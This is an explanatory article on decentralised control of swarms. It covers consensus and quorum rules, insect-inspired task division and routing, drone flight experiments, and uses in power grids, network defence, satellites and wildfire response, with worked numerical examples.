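A bottleneck can cancel the benefit of many links. *Stochastic versus deterministic consensus dynamics on graphs* (2019) compares two networks of 20 units and finds that the one with two clusters joined by a single link agrees more slowly, even though it has more links. Suppose two groups of ten units, each fully connected, are joined by one link. The time constant for agreement is 0.1 seconds in either group alone but 5.9 seconds for all 20 units together.

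Small-world networks are hard to build with short-range radios, because a drone can't connect to one on the far side of the swarm. In the 100-drone experiment, reception typically began to degrade beyond 80 metres. When each unit has a fixed number of neighbours, the eigenvalue can fall towards zero as the network grows, according to *Scalability and Fragility in Bounded-Degree Consensus Networks* (2019). This only slows agreement under the basic rule, but some more complex rules, such as those in which units adjust how quickly their acceleration changes, stop working once the network exceeds a certain size.

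The 0.01 seconds for the fully connected group is not achievable in practice, because messages take time to arrive. If the units act on values that are too old, they overshoot and the disagreement grows. According to Olfati-Saber and colleagues, the delay must be less than π/2 divided by the largest eigenvalue. That is 0.39 seconds for the ring of 100, but only 0.016 seconds for the fully connected group.

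Designers can change the link strength to suit the delay. If messages take 0.1 seconds, the ring can use a strength of almost 4, but its time constant is still more than a minute. The fully connected group must use a strength below 0.16, but it would still settle within about a second.

Decentralised control is not always fast. A central computer that receives data from 100 units in turn, for 10 milliseconds each, has all their values after one second and can broadcast the average in one more message. If every unit can hear all the others, each can calculate the average itself after the same second. Agreement becomes slow when a large group has to relay all its information over short-range links.

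Many tasks don't require the whole group to agree, though. To avoid a collision, a drone needs to coordinate only with nearby drones. In simulations by Balázs and colleagues, 5,000 drones progressed towards their destinations at almost the same speed as 100 drones at the same density. But dangerously close approaches increased faster than the number of drones, with about 270 times as many approaches for 50 times as many drones.

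### Choosing among options

Averaging works for altitudes but not for a choice between separate options. If half the drones plan to pass a tree on the left and half on the right, the average route leads into the trunk. For such choices, engineers have borrowed a method from honeybees.

When a colony divides, thousands of bees leave with the old queen and need a new nest. In *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms*, Seeley, Visscher and Passino describe how the biologist Martin Lindauer noticed bees dancing on the surface of such a swarm without carrying nectar or pollen. These bees were scouts advertising possible nest sites.

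*Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* describes the process with an equation. Let *x*ᵢ be the share of bees committed to site *i* and *u* the share not committed to any site:

rate of change of *x*ᵢ = *γ*ᵢ*u* − *α*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + *ρ*ᵢ*ux*ᵢ − sum of *β*ⱼᵢ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ over the other sites *j*

The first term counts uncommitted bees that discover the site by themselves, and the second counts supporters that lose interest. The third is recruitment by dancing, which speeds up as the site gains supporters. The last is the effect of stop signals, which scouts give to bees dancing for a rival site. After several signals, a dancer becomes uncommitted again. The colony chooses a site once its supporters reach a set number, called a quorum.

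Stop signals help to break ties. Suppose that, out of 100 scouts, 40 support one site and 30 support an equally good one. The signals come from meetings between the two camps, so they remove the same number from each, say six, leaving 34 and 24. If the 12 freed scouts then join the camps in proportion to their size, seven go to the larger camp and five to the smaller, making the count 41 to 29. The larger camp's share of the committed scouts has risen from 57% to 59%. Without stop signals, recruitment would leave the shares unchanged, and independent discoveries would bring them closer together.

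*Model of the best-of-N nest-site selection process in honeybees* (2017) finds that a swarm chooses best when its bees signal at an intermediate rate. If they signal too rarely, the swarm struggles to agree, and if they signal too often, it commits to mediocre sites that scouts happened to find early.

A larger quorum also makes the decision slower but more accurate. Suppose a swarm must choose between two sites. A scout reports every 10 seconds, and each scout independently has a 70% chance of preferring the better site. The swarm chooses the first site whose votes reach the quorum.

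| Quorum | Chance of choosing the better site | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 70% | 10 s |
| 2 votes | 78% | 24 s |
| 3 votes | 84% | 39 s |
| 5 votes | 90% | 69 s |

If the swarm has 60 seconds to decide, a quorum of three always produces a decision in time, because five reports are enough to give one site three votes. A quorum of five would do so in only 43% of cases.

The gain in accuracy depends on the scouts judging the sites independently. *Computational model of collective nest selection by ants with heterogeneous acceptance thresholds* explains that a quorum pools the judgements of several individuals, which overcomes their individual errors. If the same flaw misled every scout, the chance of choosing the better site would stay at 70%, however high the quorum.

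Rock ants change their quorum when a move is urgent, according to *How ants use quorum sensing to estimate the average quality*. Before they reach the quorum, they lead nestmates to the new site one at a time, which is very slow. Afterwards they carry the others there. Cai and Sofge (2019) developed a similar rule that lets robot swarms trade some accuracy for speed when a threat such as bad weather or an attack approaches. Because the rule adjusts to urgency, nobody outside the swarm has to choose the quorum during an emergency. But designers must still decide in advance what counts as urgent and how many wrong choices are acceptable.

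### Decentralised flights outdoors

Most of these rules have never controlled a real swarm outdoors. Phillips and colleagues surveyed 330 papers on swarms and multi-robot systems from four conference series over five years. Only 8% included an outdoor experiment, and only 1% involved more than three drones outdoors.

*Outdoor flocking and formation flight with autonomous aerial robots* (2014) reports the first decentralised outdoor flock of multi-rotor drones, in which up to ten drones did all their calculations on board. Members of the same research community in Budapest flew 30 drones in 2018 and 52 in 2020. In 2022, ten palm-sized drones from Zhejiang University flew through a bamboo forest using depth cameras and on-board computers, according to The Star's *Drone swarms can now navigate themselves through thick forest* (2022).

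The largest flight described in detail is still the 100-drone traffic experiment by Balázs and colleagues, published in a journal in 2025. The drones flew to random points on the edge of a circle 250 metres across, in two layers 14 metres apart. Their travel speed was 6 metres per second, but detours cut their effective speed towards their destinations to 3.57. A simulation with the same settings had predicted 3.52. No drones collided, but some came dangerously close, and Balázs and colleagues recommend larger safety distances for anyone repeating the experiment.

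In ABC News' *Data on animal movements help Hungarian researchers create a swarm*, Gábor Vásárhelyi, one of the researchers, said that once the drones have their task, "we can switch off the ground control station". The traffic rules ran entirely on board, but during the experiment a ground station sent corrections that made the satellite positions more accurate. Without these corrections, the drones could still fly but would need more space between them.

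Newer experiments use fewer drones. In April 2025, Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues flew ten drones in gusts of up to 33 km/h (*Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms*, 2025). Each drone adjusted its course to the two neighbours that influenced it most. When the experimenters strengthened the alignment rule, the drones went from a loose swarm to a common heading in about 5 seconds. After they weakened it, the flock took about 15 seconds to loosen again. When another drone flew at the flock, the ten scattered or turned and were back in order within 5 to 6 seconds.

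These are useful measurements of how quickly a real group can agree, but the flock relied on a ground station, which received position data once a second and relayed commands back twice a second. The experiment therefore tested the local rules under real wind and delay, but not whether the drones could operate without an outside computer.

Other studies have tested small groups of drones that rely less on outside help. *Visibility-Aware Cooperative Tracking with Decentralized LiDAR-Based Aerial Swarms* (2025) describes four drones that used laser scanners and on-board computers to follow a fifth through dense forest at up to 3 metres per second. They did not collide or lose sight of it. In *Distributed Stochastic Optimal Control for Pattern-Oriented Swarms* (2026), four drones flew outdoors without any external positioning equipment. Their computers were slower than the graphics hardware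 used in simulation, so the drones could compare fewer possible manoeuvres in each cycle.

Phillips and colleagues' eight drones also avoided all collisions in six group flights. The team had first written the safety check in Python, which was too slow for the drones' computers. They had also found a centralised approach too unreliable, because small drones can carry only weak radios.

Accurate positioning is still a problem for fast swarms. *SwarmNxt* (2026) reports indoor flights with six drones, and with four that used cameras to avoid obstacles. The four flew for a total of 30 minutes without a collision, but the system tracked the drones' positions with external cameras because on-board methods were not yet accurate or fast enough. So far, large outdoor groups have relied on satellite positioning under an open sky, and only small groups have been able to work under trees.

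### Central and decentralised control compared

Hu, Bruno and colleagues (2018), in *To Centralize or Not to Centralize*, measured central and distributed control on the same tasks, such as flying routes and recognising people or buildings. They used 12 real drones and a simulator, which they had checked against the real drones and usually set to 1,000 drones. Under central control, a server knew every drone's location, battery level and sensors, and chose the most suitable drone for each task. Under distributed control, each free drone took the first task on a shared list that its sensors and battery could handle.

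| | Central control | Distributed control |
|---|---|---|
| **Delay in assigning a task** | Short with 12 drones; with 1,000, similar to the length of the task itself and sometimes longer | Short with 12 drones and almost unchanged with 1,000 |
| **Quality of the assignment** | Better, so drones finished tasks sooner | Worse, because no drone knew about the others |
| **10% of drones repeatedly out of contact** | Longer delays while the server gave their tasks to other drones | Completed tasks took 56% longer than under central control, and another 18% were never finished |

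The last row is surprising, because decentralised control is supposed to cope better with losses. But the drones in this system didn't communicate, so if one dropped out with a task, no other drone knew that the task needed doing. Hu and colleagues suggest that letting neighbouring drones exchange information could narrow the gap in quality. It might also let them notice when a neighbour is missing. The result therefore counts more against drones that work in isolation than against decentralised control in general.

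The experiment also did not test the loss of the server, the failure that most threatens central control. That loss would also have disrupted the distributed drones, since their task list was stored in the same cloud system. The delays of central control reflect the hardware and software of 2018. About a third of the time went to exchanging messages and the rest to checking the drones' status and assigning tasks, so faster servers and better software should let one system handle more drones.

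Kelly, Soorati and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs of Dynamic Control Structure in Human-swarm Systems*, found that decentralised swarms scale better and are more resilient, but are less efficient and can overload their human operators with data. They propose a flexible mix of hierarchy and decentralised control.

Vásárhelyi (2026) has also come to favour a mixture of central and local control. In *Drone Swarms*, he writes that his team had "blindly believed" that decentralisation was the only future of drone swarms. But a market for decentralised swarms never really developed, and the largest swarms in use, in drone shows and military operations, are centrally controlled. He has a commercial interest in central control because he runs a company that develops software for drone shows, but he has also helped to build some of the largest decentralised swarms. He recommends keeping as much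 central control as possible and letting the drones make only the decisions that clearly benefit from being made locally, such as how to avoid a collision at the last minute.

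## How a swarm divides its work and finds routes

Dividing work differs from agreeing on an altitude because the drones have to end up doing different things, without crowding onto some tasks and neglecting others. A central computer can assign each unit a task. Without one, units can respond to how urgent each task is, leave marks for one another, or bid for tasks.

### Letting urgent tasks attract workers

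A response threshold is the strength of demand at which a unit has an even chance of taking up a task. The usual rule is:

probability of taking up the task = *s*² / (*s*² + *θ*²)

Here *s* is the strength of the demand and *θ* is the unit's threshold. When *s* is 4, a unit with a threshold of 2 takes up the task with probability 16 / (16 + 4) = 0.8, and a unit with a threshold of 8 takes it up with probability 16 / (16 + 64) = 0.2. Units with low thresholds therefore do most of the work while demand is low, and the others join in as demand rises.

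Demand for a task grows while nobody attends to it. *A Shared Threshold Rule for Ants and Workers* uses a version of the model in which demand rises by a fixed amount each period and falls as more units work. Suppose 20 cleaning robots each decide every minute whether to clean. Ten are eager, with a threshold of 2, and ten are reluctant, with a threshold of 8. New dirt adds 1 to the demand each minute, and each working robot removes 0.1. At a demand of 4, ten robots work on average and remove dirt as fast as it arrives, until five of the eager robots break down.

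| | Demand | Eager robots working | Reluctant robots working | Total working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the breakdowns | 4.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| Just after | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Ten minutes later | 6.5 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 8.6 |
| In the long run | 8.4 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 10.0 |

The remaining robots end up doing as much work as all 20 did before, although none of them detects the breakdowns. But the floor stays dirtier, because the reluctant robots keep working only when demand is higher. If all ten eager robots broke down, the other ten could keep up only if they all worked every minute. The rule never makes it certain that a robot will work in a given minute, so the dirt would build up without limit.

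The rule comes from research on insects. In ants of the genus *Pheidole*, small workers called minors normally do most of the jobs. In experiments reported in *The relation between caste ratios and division of labor*, Wilson (1984) changed the proportions of minors and large workers, called majors. When majors made up at least half of a colony, they became almost as active as the minors within an hour and took on nearly as many kinds of task. They returned to their earlier behavior when Wilson restored the original proportions. Bonabeau, Deneubourg and Theraulaz showed that fixed thresholds can account for these observations.

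Thresholds can also change with experience. In *Response threshold reinforcement and division of labour in insect societies*, Theraulaz, Bonabeau and Deneubourg simulated workers whose threshold for a task fell while they did it and rose while they did not. Initially identical workers became specialists. In one simulation, the researchers removed all 50 specialists in one task from a colony of 100. The other 50 began to take over only if the specialists were away for more than 1,700 time units. If the absence lasted more than 3,700, the replacements tended to keep the job even when the specialists returned. Robots that learned like this would waste less time switching between jobs, but they would be slower to take over the work of lost robots.

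Real ants seem to follow more complicated rules. In *Response thresholds alone cannot explain empirical patterns of division of labor*, Ulrich, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2021) tracked the ants in 120 small colonies. The simple threshold model predicts that two types of ant will behave more differently when they share a colony, but two genetic lines became more alike. The model matched all the results only after the team also let ants differ in efficiency and larvae differ in how much care they needed. Engineers can use the threshold rule whether or not ants follow it, but if they mix fast and slow robots and adjust only the thresholds, they may misjudge which robots will do which tasks.

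A unit that follows the rule needs its own threshold and the strength of the demand, but not the number of other units or what they are doing. Sensing the demand can be hard, since a robot at one end of a warehouse may not detect dirt at the other. *Evolution of self-organized division of labor in a response threshold model* notes that many models assume every unit senses the same demand. It also describes a study in which local cues gave similar results, at least with a single task.

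### Leaving marks for others

Stigmergy is coordination through marks left in a shared environment. The biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the term in 1959 to explain how termites build their nests. The best-known demonstration is the double-bridge experiment, which Goss, Aron and Deneubourg (1989) described in *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant*. A bridge with two branches, one twice as long as the other, connects an ant nest to food. The ants lay a scent called pheromone as they walk and tend to follow it. Those that happen to take the short branch in both directions get home first, so the short branch is the first to get a second layer of scent. This attracts more ants, which add more scent.

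*Inspiration for optimization from social insect behaviour* (Bonabeau, Dorigo and Theraulaz, 2000) reports two versions of the experiment. When both branches were open from the start, the colony ended up on the short branch in most of the 14 trials. In another 18 trials, the short branch opened 30 minutes after the long one, and the colonies kept using the long branch. It already had a scent trail, and the scent of Argentine ants fades too slowly for a colony to switch.

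Programmers can make artificial trails fade faster. In ant colony optimisation, a family of methods for finding good routes or schedules, software ants repeatedly choose a route and then update its trail:

new trail = (1 − *ρ*) × old trail + sum of *Q*/*L* over the ants that used the route

*L* is the length of the route, *ρ* the fraction of the trail that evaporates in each round, and *Q* a constant. Each ant leaves more trail on a shorter route.

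Suppose 100 software ants choose between routes of length 1 and 2 in proportion to trail strength. Half of each trail evaporates every round, *Q* is 1, and both trails start at 50. In the first round, 50 ants take each route. The short trail becomes 25 + 50 × 1 = 75 and the long one 25 + 50 × ½ = 50, so 60% of the ants take the short route in the next round.

| Round | Ants on the short route | Ants on the long route | Short trail afterwards | Long trail afterwards |
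|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 75 | 50 |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 97.5 | 45 |
| 3 | 68 | 32 | 116.8 | 38.5 |

Suppose that only the long route exists at first. Its trail levels off at 100, where the ants add 50 each round and evaporation removes 50. If the short route then opens with a faint trail of 1, about one ant in 100 tries it. The short trail at first grows by about half each round, and it overtakes the long one after 12 rounds. If only 1% evaporated per round, the long trail would level off at 5,000 and the short one would take more than 850 rounds to overtake it.

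Fast evaporation does not always free the ants from the long route. If they choose in proportion to the square of the trail strength, the short route starts with a weight of 1 against the long route's 10,000. Almost no ant tries the short route, so its trail fades faster than the ants renew it. Some versions keep a minimum amount of trail on every route, but this helps only if the minimum attracts more than an occasional ant.

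The same method can tackle much larger problems, such as finding the shortest tour that visits each of many cities once. Each simulated ant chooses its next city by considering both the trail and the distance, and lays its own trail only after completing a tour. Bonabeau and colleagues report that the simplest version performed poorly with many cities, while improved versions were competitive with the best general-purpose methods of the time. The method does less well on randomly generated problems, because their good solutions have few parts in common for the trails to reinforce. Such a program uses the ants' rule but can run on a single computer instead of a swarm of machines.

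In a physical swarm, each unit needs only to read and change the marks where it is, so units don't have to meet or be there at the same time. But something has to hold the marks, as a network node does when it stores a number. Drones can't leave a trail in the air. They could write to a shared digital map instead, but they would then need the communication links that physical marks make unnecessary.

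### Bidding for tasks

Thresholds and trails divide work only roughly, so three robots may clean the same corner while another stays dirty. When each task needs exactly one unit, the units can hold an auction without an auctioneer. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) introduced a widely used method for this, the consensus-based bundle algorithm.

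Each unit first builds a list of tasks, called a bundle. It starts with the task worth most to it, then repeatedly adds the task that would contribute most given those already on the list, until the list is full. Its bid for a task is the value the task adds to the list, and it may include a task only if its bid beats the highest bid it knows of.

Each unit then sends its neighbours the highest bid it has recorded for each task, along with which unit made it and how recent the information is. A unit that is outbid on a task removes it from its list, along with every task it added later, because it calculated those later bids assuming it would also do the lost task. It then bids again. The process ends when no unit has any changes left to make.

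Suppose a red and a blue drone can each take up to two of three tasks, A, B and C.

| | Red drone | Blue drone |
|---|---|---|
| First bids | 10 for A, then 8 for B | 12 for A, then 6 for C |
| After exchanging bids | Loses A, so gives up both A and B | Keeps A and C |
| Second bids | 9 for B; C would add only 4, too little to beat 6 | No change |

Red's bid for B rises from 8 to 9 because red can now fly straight there. Red ends up with B, and blue with A and C.

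Once the bids settle, no two units hold the same task, even if they began with different information about the situation. The algorithm also guarantees at least half of the highest possible total value, and it usually does better. A simple example comes close to that minimum. Suppose two drones, red and blue, can each do one task. Task A is worth 10 if red does it and 9 if blue does it. Task B is worth 9 if red does it, and blue can't do it. Red wins A and blue gets nothing, for a total of 10. If red had taken B and left A to blue, the total would have been 18.

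These guarantees rest on three assumptions. A task must never become more valuable to a unit because of the other tasks on its list. If a photograph is useless without a second one from another angle, for example, the bids may never settle. The guarantee about total value also requires accurate information, since a drone that overestimates its battery can win tasks it can't finish. Messages must also be able to reach every unit, at least by relay. If the swarm splits into two groups that can't communicate, a unit in each group can win the same task.

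The shape of the network affects the speed of an auction, just as it affects averaging. No unit can beat the highest bid, so the task it was placed on is settled once every unit has heard the bid. The next-highest bid can then settle in the same way, and so on. If all units exchange bids in step, the number of message rounds is at most the number of tasks times the number of links between the two units farthest apart. For 20 tasks and a ring of 100 units, the limit is 20 × 50 = 1,000 rounds, or 100 seconds at ten rounds per second. If all the units could hear one another, the limit would be two seconds.

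When new tasks arrive, a swarm may have to repeat some of this work. *Partial Replanning for Decentralized Dynamic Task Allocation*, by Buckman, How and Choi, extends the algorithm so that a team can add a new task without reallocating all the old ones.

Losing a robot is harder to handle with auctions than with thresholds. When a cleaning robot that works by thresholds breaks down, the dirt it leaves behind attracts other robots. But if a drone wins a task at auction and then crashes, the others still have it recorded as the winner. Unless they notice that it has gone silent and reopen the bidding, the task will go undone, as some tasks did in the experiment by Hu and colleagues, where the drones did not communicate.

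### Routing with software ants

Data crosses a network in packets, which pass from node to node. Each node has a routing table that determines which neighbour should receive a packet for a given destination. The table has to change as links become congested, but no node has current information about the whole network. *AntNet* (Di Caro and Dorigo, 1998) addresses this problem with stigmergy. Its routing tables contain probabilities, which software ants update as they travel.

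In the main experiments, every node sent out a "forward ant" every 0.3 seconds. This is a small packet with a randomly chosen destination, weighted towards those that receive more of the node's traffic. The ant waits in the same queues as ordinary data, so it meets the same delays. At each node it chooses the next one at random, favouring neighbours with a high probability in the table and a short queue. It carries a list of the nodes it has visited and the time it took to reach each one. If its path loops, it deletes the loop from the list.

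At the destination, the forward ant hands its list to a "backward ant", which returns along the same path with priority over data. At each node on the way, the backward ant compares the forward ant's travel time from there to the destination with the times of recent trips. The result is a reward, *r*, between 0 and 1, which is larger for faster trips. The node then updates its entries for that destination:

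- For the neighbour on the ant's path: new probability = old probability + *r* × (1 − old probability).
- For every other neighbour: new probability = old probability − *r* × old probability.

Suppose a node sends packets for one destination to three neighbours with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An ant returns through the third neighbour with a reward of 0.25. That neighbour's probability rises to 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the others fall to 0.375 and 0.225. These decreases serve the same purpose as evaporation. Every completed trip earns some reward, so a route's probability can also rise because many ants return along it.

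AntNet picks routes for data packets at random from the same table, but makes unlikely routes even less likely. This spreads traffic over several good routes. Errors also spread less than in the rival methods, because AntNet's ants deliver travel times they have measured, whereas nodes in those methods pass their own estimates to one another.

Di Caro and Dorigo tested AntNet on three simulated networks against five other routing algorithms. One was a simplified version of OSPF (Open Shortest Path First), a standard internet protocol. They also included an idealised algorithm with complete, up-to-date information about every queue, to show how much improvement was possible. The algorithms performed similarly in light traffic but differed in heavy traffic. The delays in the last two rows of the table are the times within which 90% of the delivered packets arrived.

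| Simulated network | Data delivered | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 8 nodes, with all traffic between one pair | Almost everything with AntNet; about 15% less with the best rival and 30% less with the others | Shortest with AntNet |
| 14 nodes, based on a former US backbone | Mostly similar, but two rivals delivered about 10% more in one test | About 20% to 50% longer with the best rival than with AntNet |
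| 57 nodes, based on a Japanese backbone | Similar for all except OSPF | About ten times as long with the rivals as with AntNet |

The ants used less than 0.5% of the network's capacity. AntNet also handled a two-minute surge of traffic well. On the largest network, its delays during the surge were almost the same as the idealised algorithm's.

The paper's abstract calls AntNet superior under all the experimental conditions, but two rivals delivered more data in one test. The comparison with OSPF was also somewhat unfair, as Di Caro and Dorigo acknowledge, because the simulated version used fixed link costs, whereas real network managers can adjust them to the traffic they expect. More importantly, no node or link failed in the simulations. The experiments are good evidence that AntNet adapts to changing traffic, but they did not test how it copes with losing parts of the network, and the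 ability to cope with such losses is a common reason for wanting decentralised control. They also did not compare AntNet with a central controller, since all five rivals were decentralised.

### Ant-based methods in real networks

Most internet routing today is decentralised but does not use software ants. Many organisations use OSPF inside their own networks. Routers running OSPF share the state of their links, and each calculates the shortest routes for itself. Another protocol, BGP (Border Gateway Protocol), connects separate networks.

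Telephone companies took an interest in ant-based routing. In 2000, Bonabeau and colleagues cited news reports that British Telecom and MCI WorldCom were using algorithms based on ant colonies. Scientific American's *Swarm Smarts* describes British Telecom and France Télécom as early leaders in applying them, but MCI WorldCom as only investigating them. Neither article gives measurements from a working network, and it is unclear whether any of these companies still uses such methods.

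Packets sent along different routes can arrive out of order, and the software that manages most internet connections may wrongly treat this as packet loss and slow down. Di Caro and Dorigo left such software out of their simulator to study routing by itself, so AntNet's advantage could be smaller on a real network.

This difficulty does not arise in planning problems, because a program can finish its search before anyone acts on the result. According to Bonabeau and colleagues, ant colony optimisation was helping to route petrol trucks in Italian-speaking Switzerland in 2000.

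## Civil uses in networks, power grids, space and disasters

A haulage company can check a delivery plan before its trucks leave. When a power station fails, grid operators may have less than two seconds before customers start losing power. Five features make a task like this suitable for a swarm that nobody supervises:

- **A short time budget:** help from a person outside would come too late.
- **Useful local information:** a unit can choose well from what it senses and what its neighbours send.
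- **Many similar units:** one unit can do another's work.
- **Tolerable individual errors:** a single mistake does little damage.
- **Reversible actions:** the swarm or a person can undo a wrong move.

Having little time to respond justifies automation, but decentralised control also requires units that have useful local information and can replace one another. The harm units can do before anyone notices depends on whether the system can tolerate their errors and whether their actions can be reversed.

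If each of 100 units has a 1% chance of making a serious mistake during a mission, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. A mistake hardly matters if it is a blurred photograph that another unit can retake, and some tasks can be completed even if 40% or 50% of the robots fail. But Communications of the ACM describes research on "swarm ropes", linked robots that would help people escape from burning buildings and could not tolerate such losses. Low prices make losing robots easier to accept. The most expensive robot on Adams's team at Fort Campbell cost just under $4,000, according to Oregon State University's *Drones and swarm robotics*.

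### Power grids

European grids run on alternating current at 50 cycles a second, or 50 hertz (Hz). When a power station fails, the remaining generators have to deliver more energy than their turbines put in, so they slow down and the frequency falls. It falls almost equally across the grid, so a battery can detect the loss of a power station 1,000 km away just by measuring the frequency at its own connection.

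Under droop control, each generator or battery uses that measurement to adjust its own output:

extra output = rated output × (fall in frequency / normal frequency) / droop

Engineers set the droop in advance as a percentage. At a common setting of 5%, a 5% fall in frequency would make a unit add its entire rated output, and a 0.5% fall makes it add a tenth of that.

Suppose three units on a small grid each have a droop of 5% and enough spare capacity. A fourth unit supplying 100 MW fails. The frequency settles at 49.75 Hz, where the extra output of the other three adds up to 100 MW.

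| Unit | Rated output | Extra output at 49.75 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| Gas plant | 500 MW | 50 MW |
| Hydroelectric plant | 300 MW | 30 MW |
| Battery | 200 MW | 20 MW |

The three share the work in proportion to their size, although none has any data about the others. If the battery also failed to respond, the two plants would cover the gap at 49.69 Hz.

Droop control deliberately leaves the frequency a little low, because if every unit tried to restore exactly 50 Hz, tiny differences between their meters would make some raise their output while others cut it. A central controller then adjusts selected power stations over the next few minutes until the frequency returns to normal.

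In continental Europe, automatic switches start to disconnect customers at 49 Hz. If the spinning machines in the example store enough energy to supply 1,000 MW for four seconds, losing 100 MW makes the frequency fall at first by 50 × 100 / (2 × 1,000 × 4) = 0.625 Hz per second. If nothing responded, the frequency would fall from 50 Hz to 49 Hz in 1.6 seconds. Turbines take several seconds to react, so a small grid like this one needs some faster units, such as batteries, which can react in a fraction of a second.

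People still decide how much spare capacity to keep and how strongly each unit should respond, and the local rules can use only the reserves that people have arranged. In December 2017, a coal-fired unit in the Australian state of Victoria failed while producing 560 MW. The Hornsdale battery, in South Australia, reacted almost at once and raised its output by up to 7.3 MW, or 1.3% of the loss. Other plants supplied most of the rest. In August 2019, Britain lost more generation after a lightning strike than its reserves could replace. The frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, and automatic switches cut off about 1.1 million customers.

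Engineers would not usually call this a swarm. The machines are of very different kinds, exchange no messages and respond to the grid's shared frequency instead of to particular neighbours. Control room operators also watch the grid constantly, even if they can't help in the first seconds. Whether to call it a swarm is partly a matter of habit, because every machine both changes the frequency and responds to it, much as ants lay and follow a trail. But grid engineers want a response they can calculate in advance, and they would treat any surprising group behaviour as a fault.

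### Network defence

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or network with traffic, often from thousands of hijacked devices, until ordinary visitors can't get through. In May 2025, Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for millions of websites, blocked an attack that peaked at 7.3 terabits per second. The attack lasted 45 seconds, so it would have ended before an engineer who took a minute to read the alert could respond.

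Cloudflare's defence is largely decentralised. Its data centres around the world share the same internet addresses, so the flood splits among them. Each server samples the packets it receives and looks for features that the hostile ones have in common. When it finds a reliable pattern, it drops matching packets. Servers also send their most useful patterns to others in the same data centre and across the network.

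This task passes all five tests. An attack lasts seconds, the servers are interchangeable, and each receives its own share of the flood. A bad filter may turn away real visitors, but software can remove it quickly. Cloudflare's engineers write the detection software and customers can adjust its sensitivity, so people control the settings without having to approve each filter.

Defences against intruders are usually automatic but centrally controlled. An intruder who has taken over one office computer normally tries to reach others. The security company CrowdStrike put the average time this took in 2024 at 48 minutes, and the fastest at 51 seconds. A person could often respond within the average time, but not within the fastest. Microsoft's automatic attack disruption therefore acts without waiting for approval. It combines signals from computers, email and user accounts in a central service,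 which can disable a hijacked account or cut off an infected machine. Security staff can reverse these actions.

Central control suits this task because the evidence is scattered across computers, and each has too little to decide by itself. An odd login on one computer and an unusual email on another may each look harmless, and only a system that receives both can connect them.

Researchers have tried to avoid this problem with software ants, which AntNet uses to find routes. In the Digital Ants project, from Wake Forest University and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, small programs moved between computers checking for signs of trouble and left digital trails that attracted more ants. In a 2009 test on 64 computers, the ants found a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. The design still had human supervisors at the top, and the test network was far smaller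 than those Cloudflare or Microsoft protect.

### Spacecraft

A satellite in low orbit travels at about 7.5 km per second and can contact any one ground station for only about ten minutes at a time. If it crosses a disturbance 500 km wide in the upper atmosphere, it has 67 seconds to choose its measurements, often while out of contact with operators.

In July 2023, NASA launched four small satellites called Starling to test whether spacecraft could make such choices together. One experiment, Distributed Spacecraft Autonomy, used signals from GPS satellites. The ionosphere, an electrically charged part of the upper atmosphere, delays these signals slightly, so each Starling satellite could estimate how many electrons lay along a signal's path. The satellites shared their findings by radio, and their onboard software chose which signals to record next. People set the goals and loaded the software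 but did not direct the individual choices. NASA described the experiment as the first fully distributed autonomous operation of several spacecraft.

In another Starling experiment, software used pictures from the satellites' star cameras to work out where the other satellites were. The uncertainty was about 1.3% of the distance with one satellite observing (1.3 km at a distance of 100 km) and 0.6% with several (600 metres).

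NASA's laboratory tests with simulated lunar satellites suggested that Distributed Spacecraft Autonomy could work with up to 60 spacecraft. Only four spacecraft have used it in orbit, on a task where mistakes do little harm, because a satellite that picks the wrong signal wastes one measurement and can choose again moments later.

Collision avoidance is more serious, because a crash can't be undone and the debris endangers other satellites. SpaceX reported that its Starlink internet satellites made about 144,000 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to the end of May 2025, or about one every two minutes.

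Instant reactions would be useless for avoiding collisions in low orbit, where objects can approach each other at more than 10 km per second. A camera that detected debris 100 km away would give 10 seconds' warning. In that time, a weak electric thruster that accelerates a satellite by 0.0005 metres per second squared would move it only 2.5 centimetres. A ten-minute burn half a day earlier would shift the satellite by tens of kilometres along its orbit.

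Avoiding a collision therefore depends on forecasts. Radars and telescopes track objects, and the US Space Force and private companies compare the predicted orbits, often several days ahead. Starlink satellites receive collision warnings from the ground, and the software on each one decides whether to move and plans the manoeuvre. SpaceX sets the risk threshold in advance. By 2025, its satellites moved when the predicted risk of a collision exceeded about 3 in 10 million, while other operators commonly used 1 in 10,000.

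Satellites decide on board how to avoid a collision, but they rely mostly on information collected centrally. In December 2025, SpaceX said that a satellite from a recent Chinese launch had passed about 200 metres from a Starlink satellite, and blamed the lack of shared position data. On-board software can't avoid an object whose path is missing from the forecast. NASA and SpaceX have used Starling to test automatic coordination between different operators' satellites through a screening service on the ground.

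People would have enough time to approve each manoeuvre, despite the satellites' speed. At ten minutes per case, reviewing 144,000 cases in six months would take about 130 hours of work a day, or 17 people on eight-hour shifts. Automation saves that labour and avoids missed messages.

### Wildfires

XPRIZE, a non-profit that runs prize competitions, tested autonomous firefighting systems near Nenana, Alaska, in June 2026. MyRadar (2026), which won an award in the competition's satellite track, reports that each team had to find a high-risk fire in an area of 1,000 km² and put it out within 10 minutes of ignition, without disturbing decoy fires. XPRIZE's *Fighting Fire with Innovation* describes the 10-minute limit as four times faster than current best practice, which implies that the best response today takes about 40 minutes.

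XPRIZE's *Finals Testing Recap* (2026) describes an eight-hour watch with up to three fires and no human intervention. In *How to win an XPRIZE*, Mouallem reports from the site that University of Alaska volunteers still stood ready nearby to put out any fire the machines missed.

Of the 29 teams that qualified for the autonomous track, only three took the final test, and none won the grand prize. EcoPortal's *Durante una prueba, sistemas con drones autónomos vigilaron casi 400 millas cuadradas* (2026) reports that all three passed the detection stage and two sent drones to attack a fire, but no team put its fire out completely in time.

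| Team | How it looked for fires | How it responded | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anduril, a US defence company | Heat sensors on a tower and on aircraft | Software combined the data and sent the nearest suitable drone with balls of fire retardant | $1.2 million, plus $1 million for detection |
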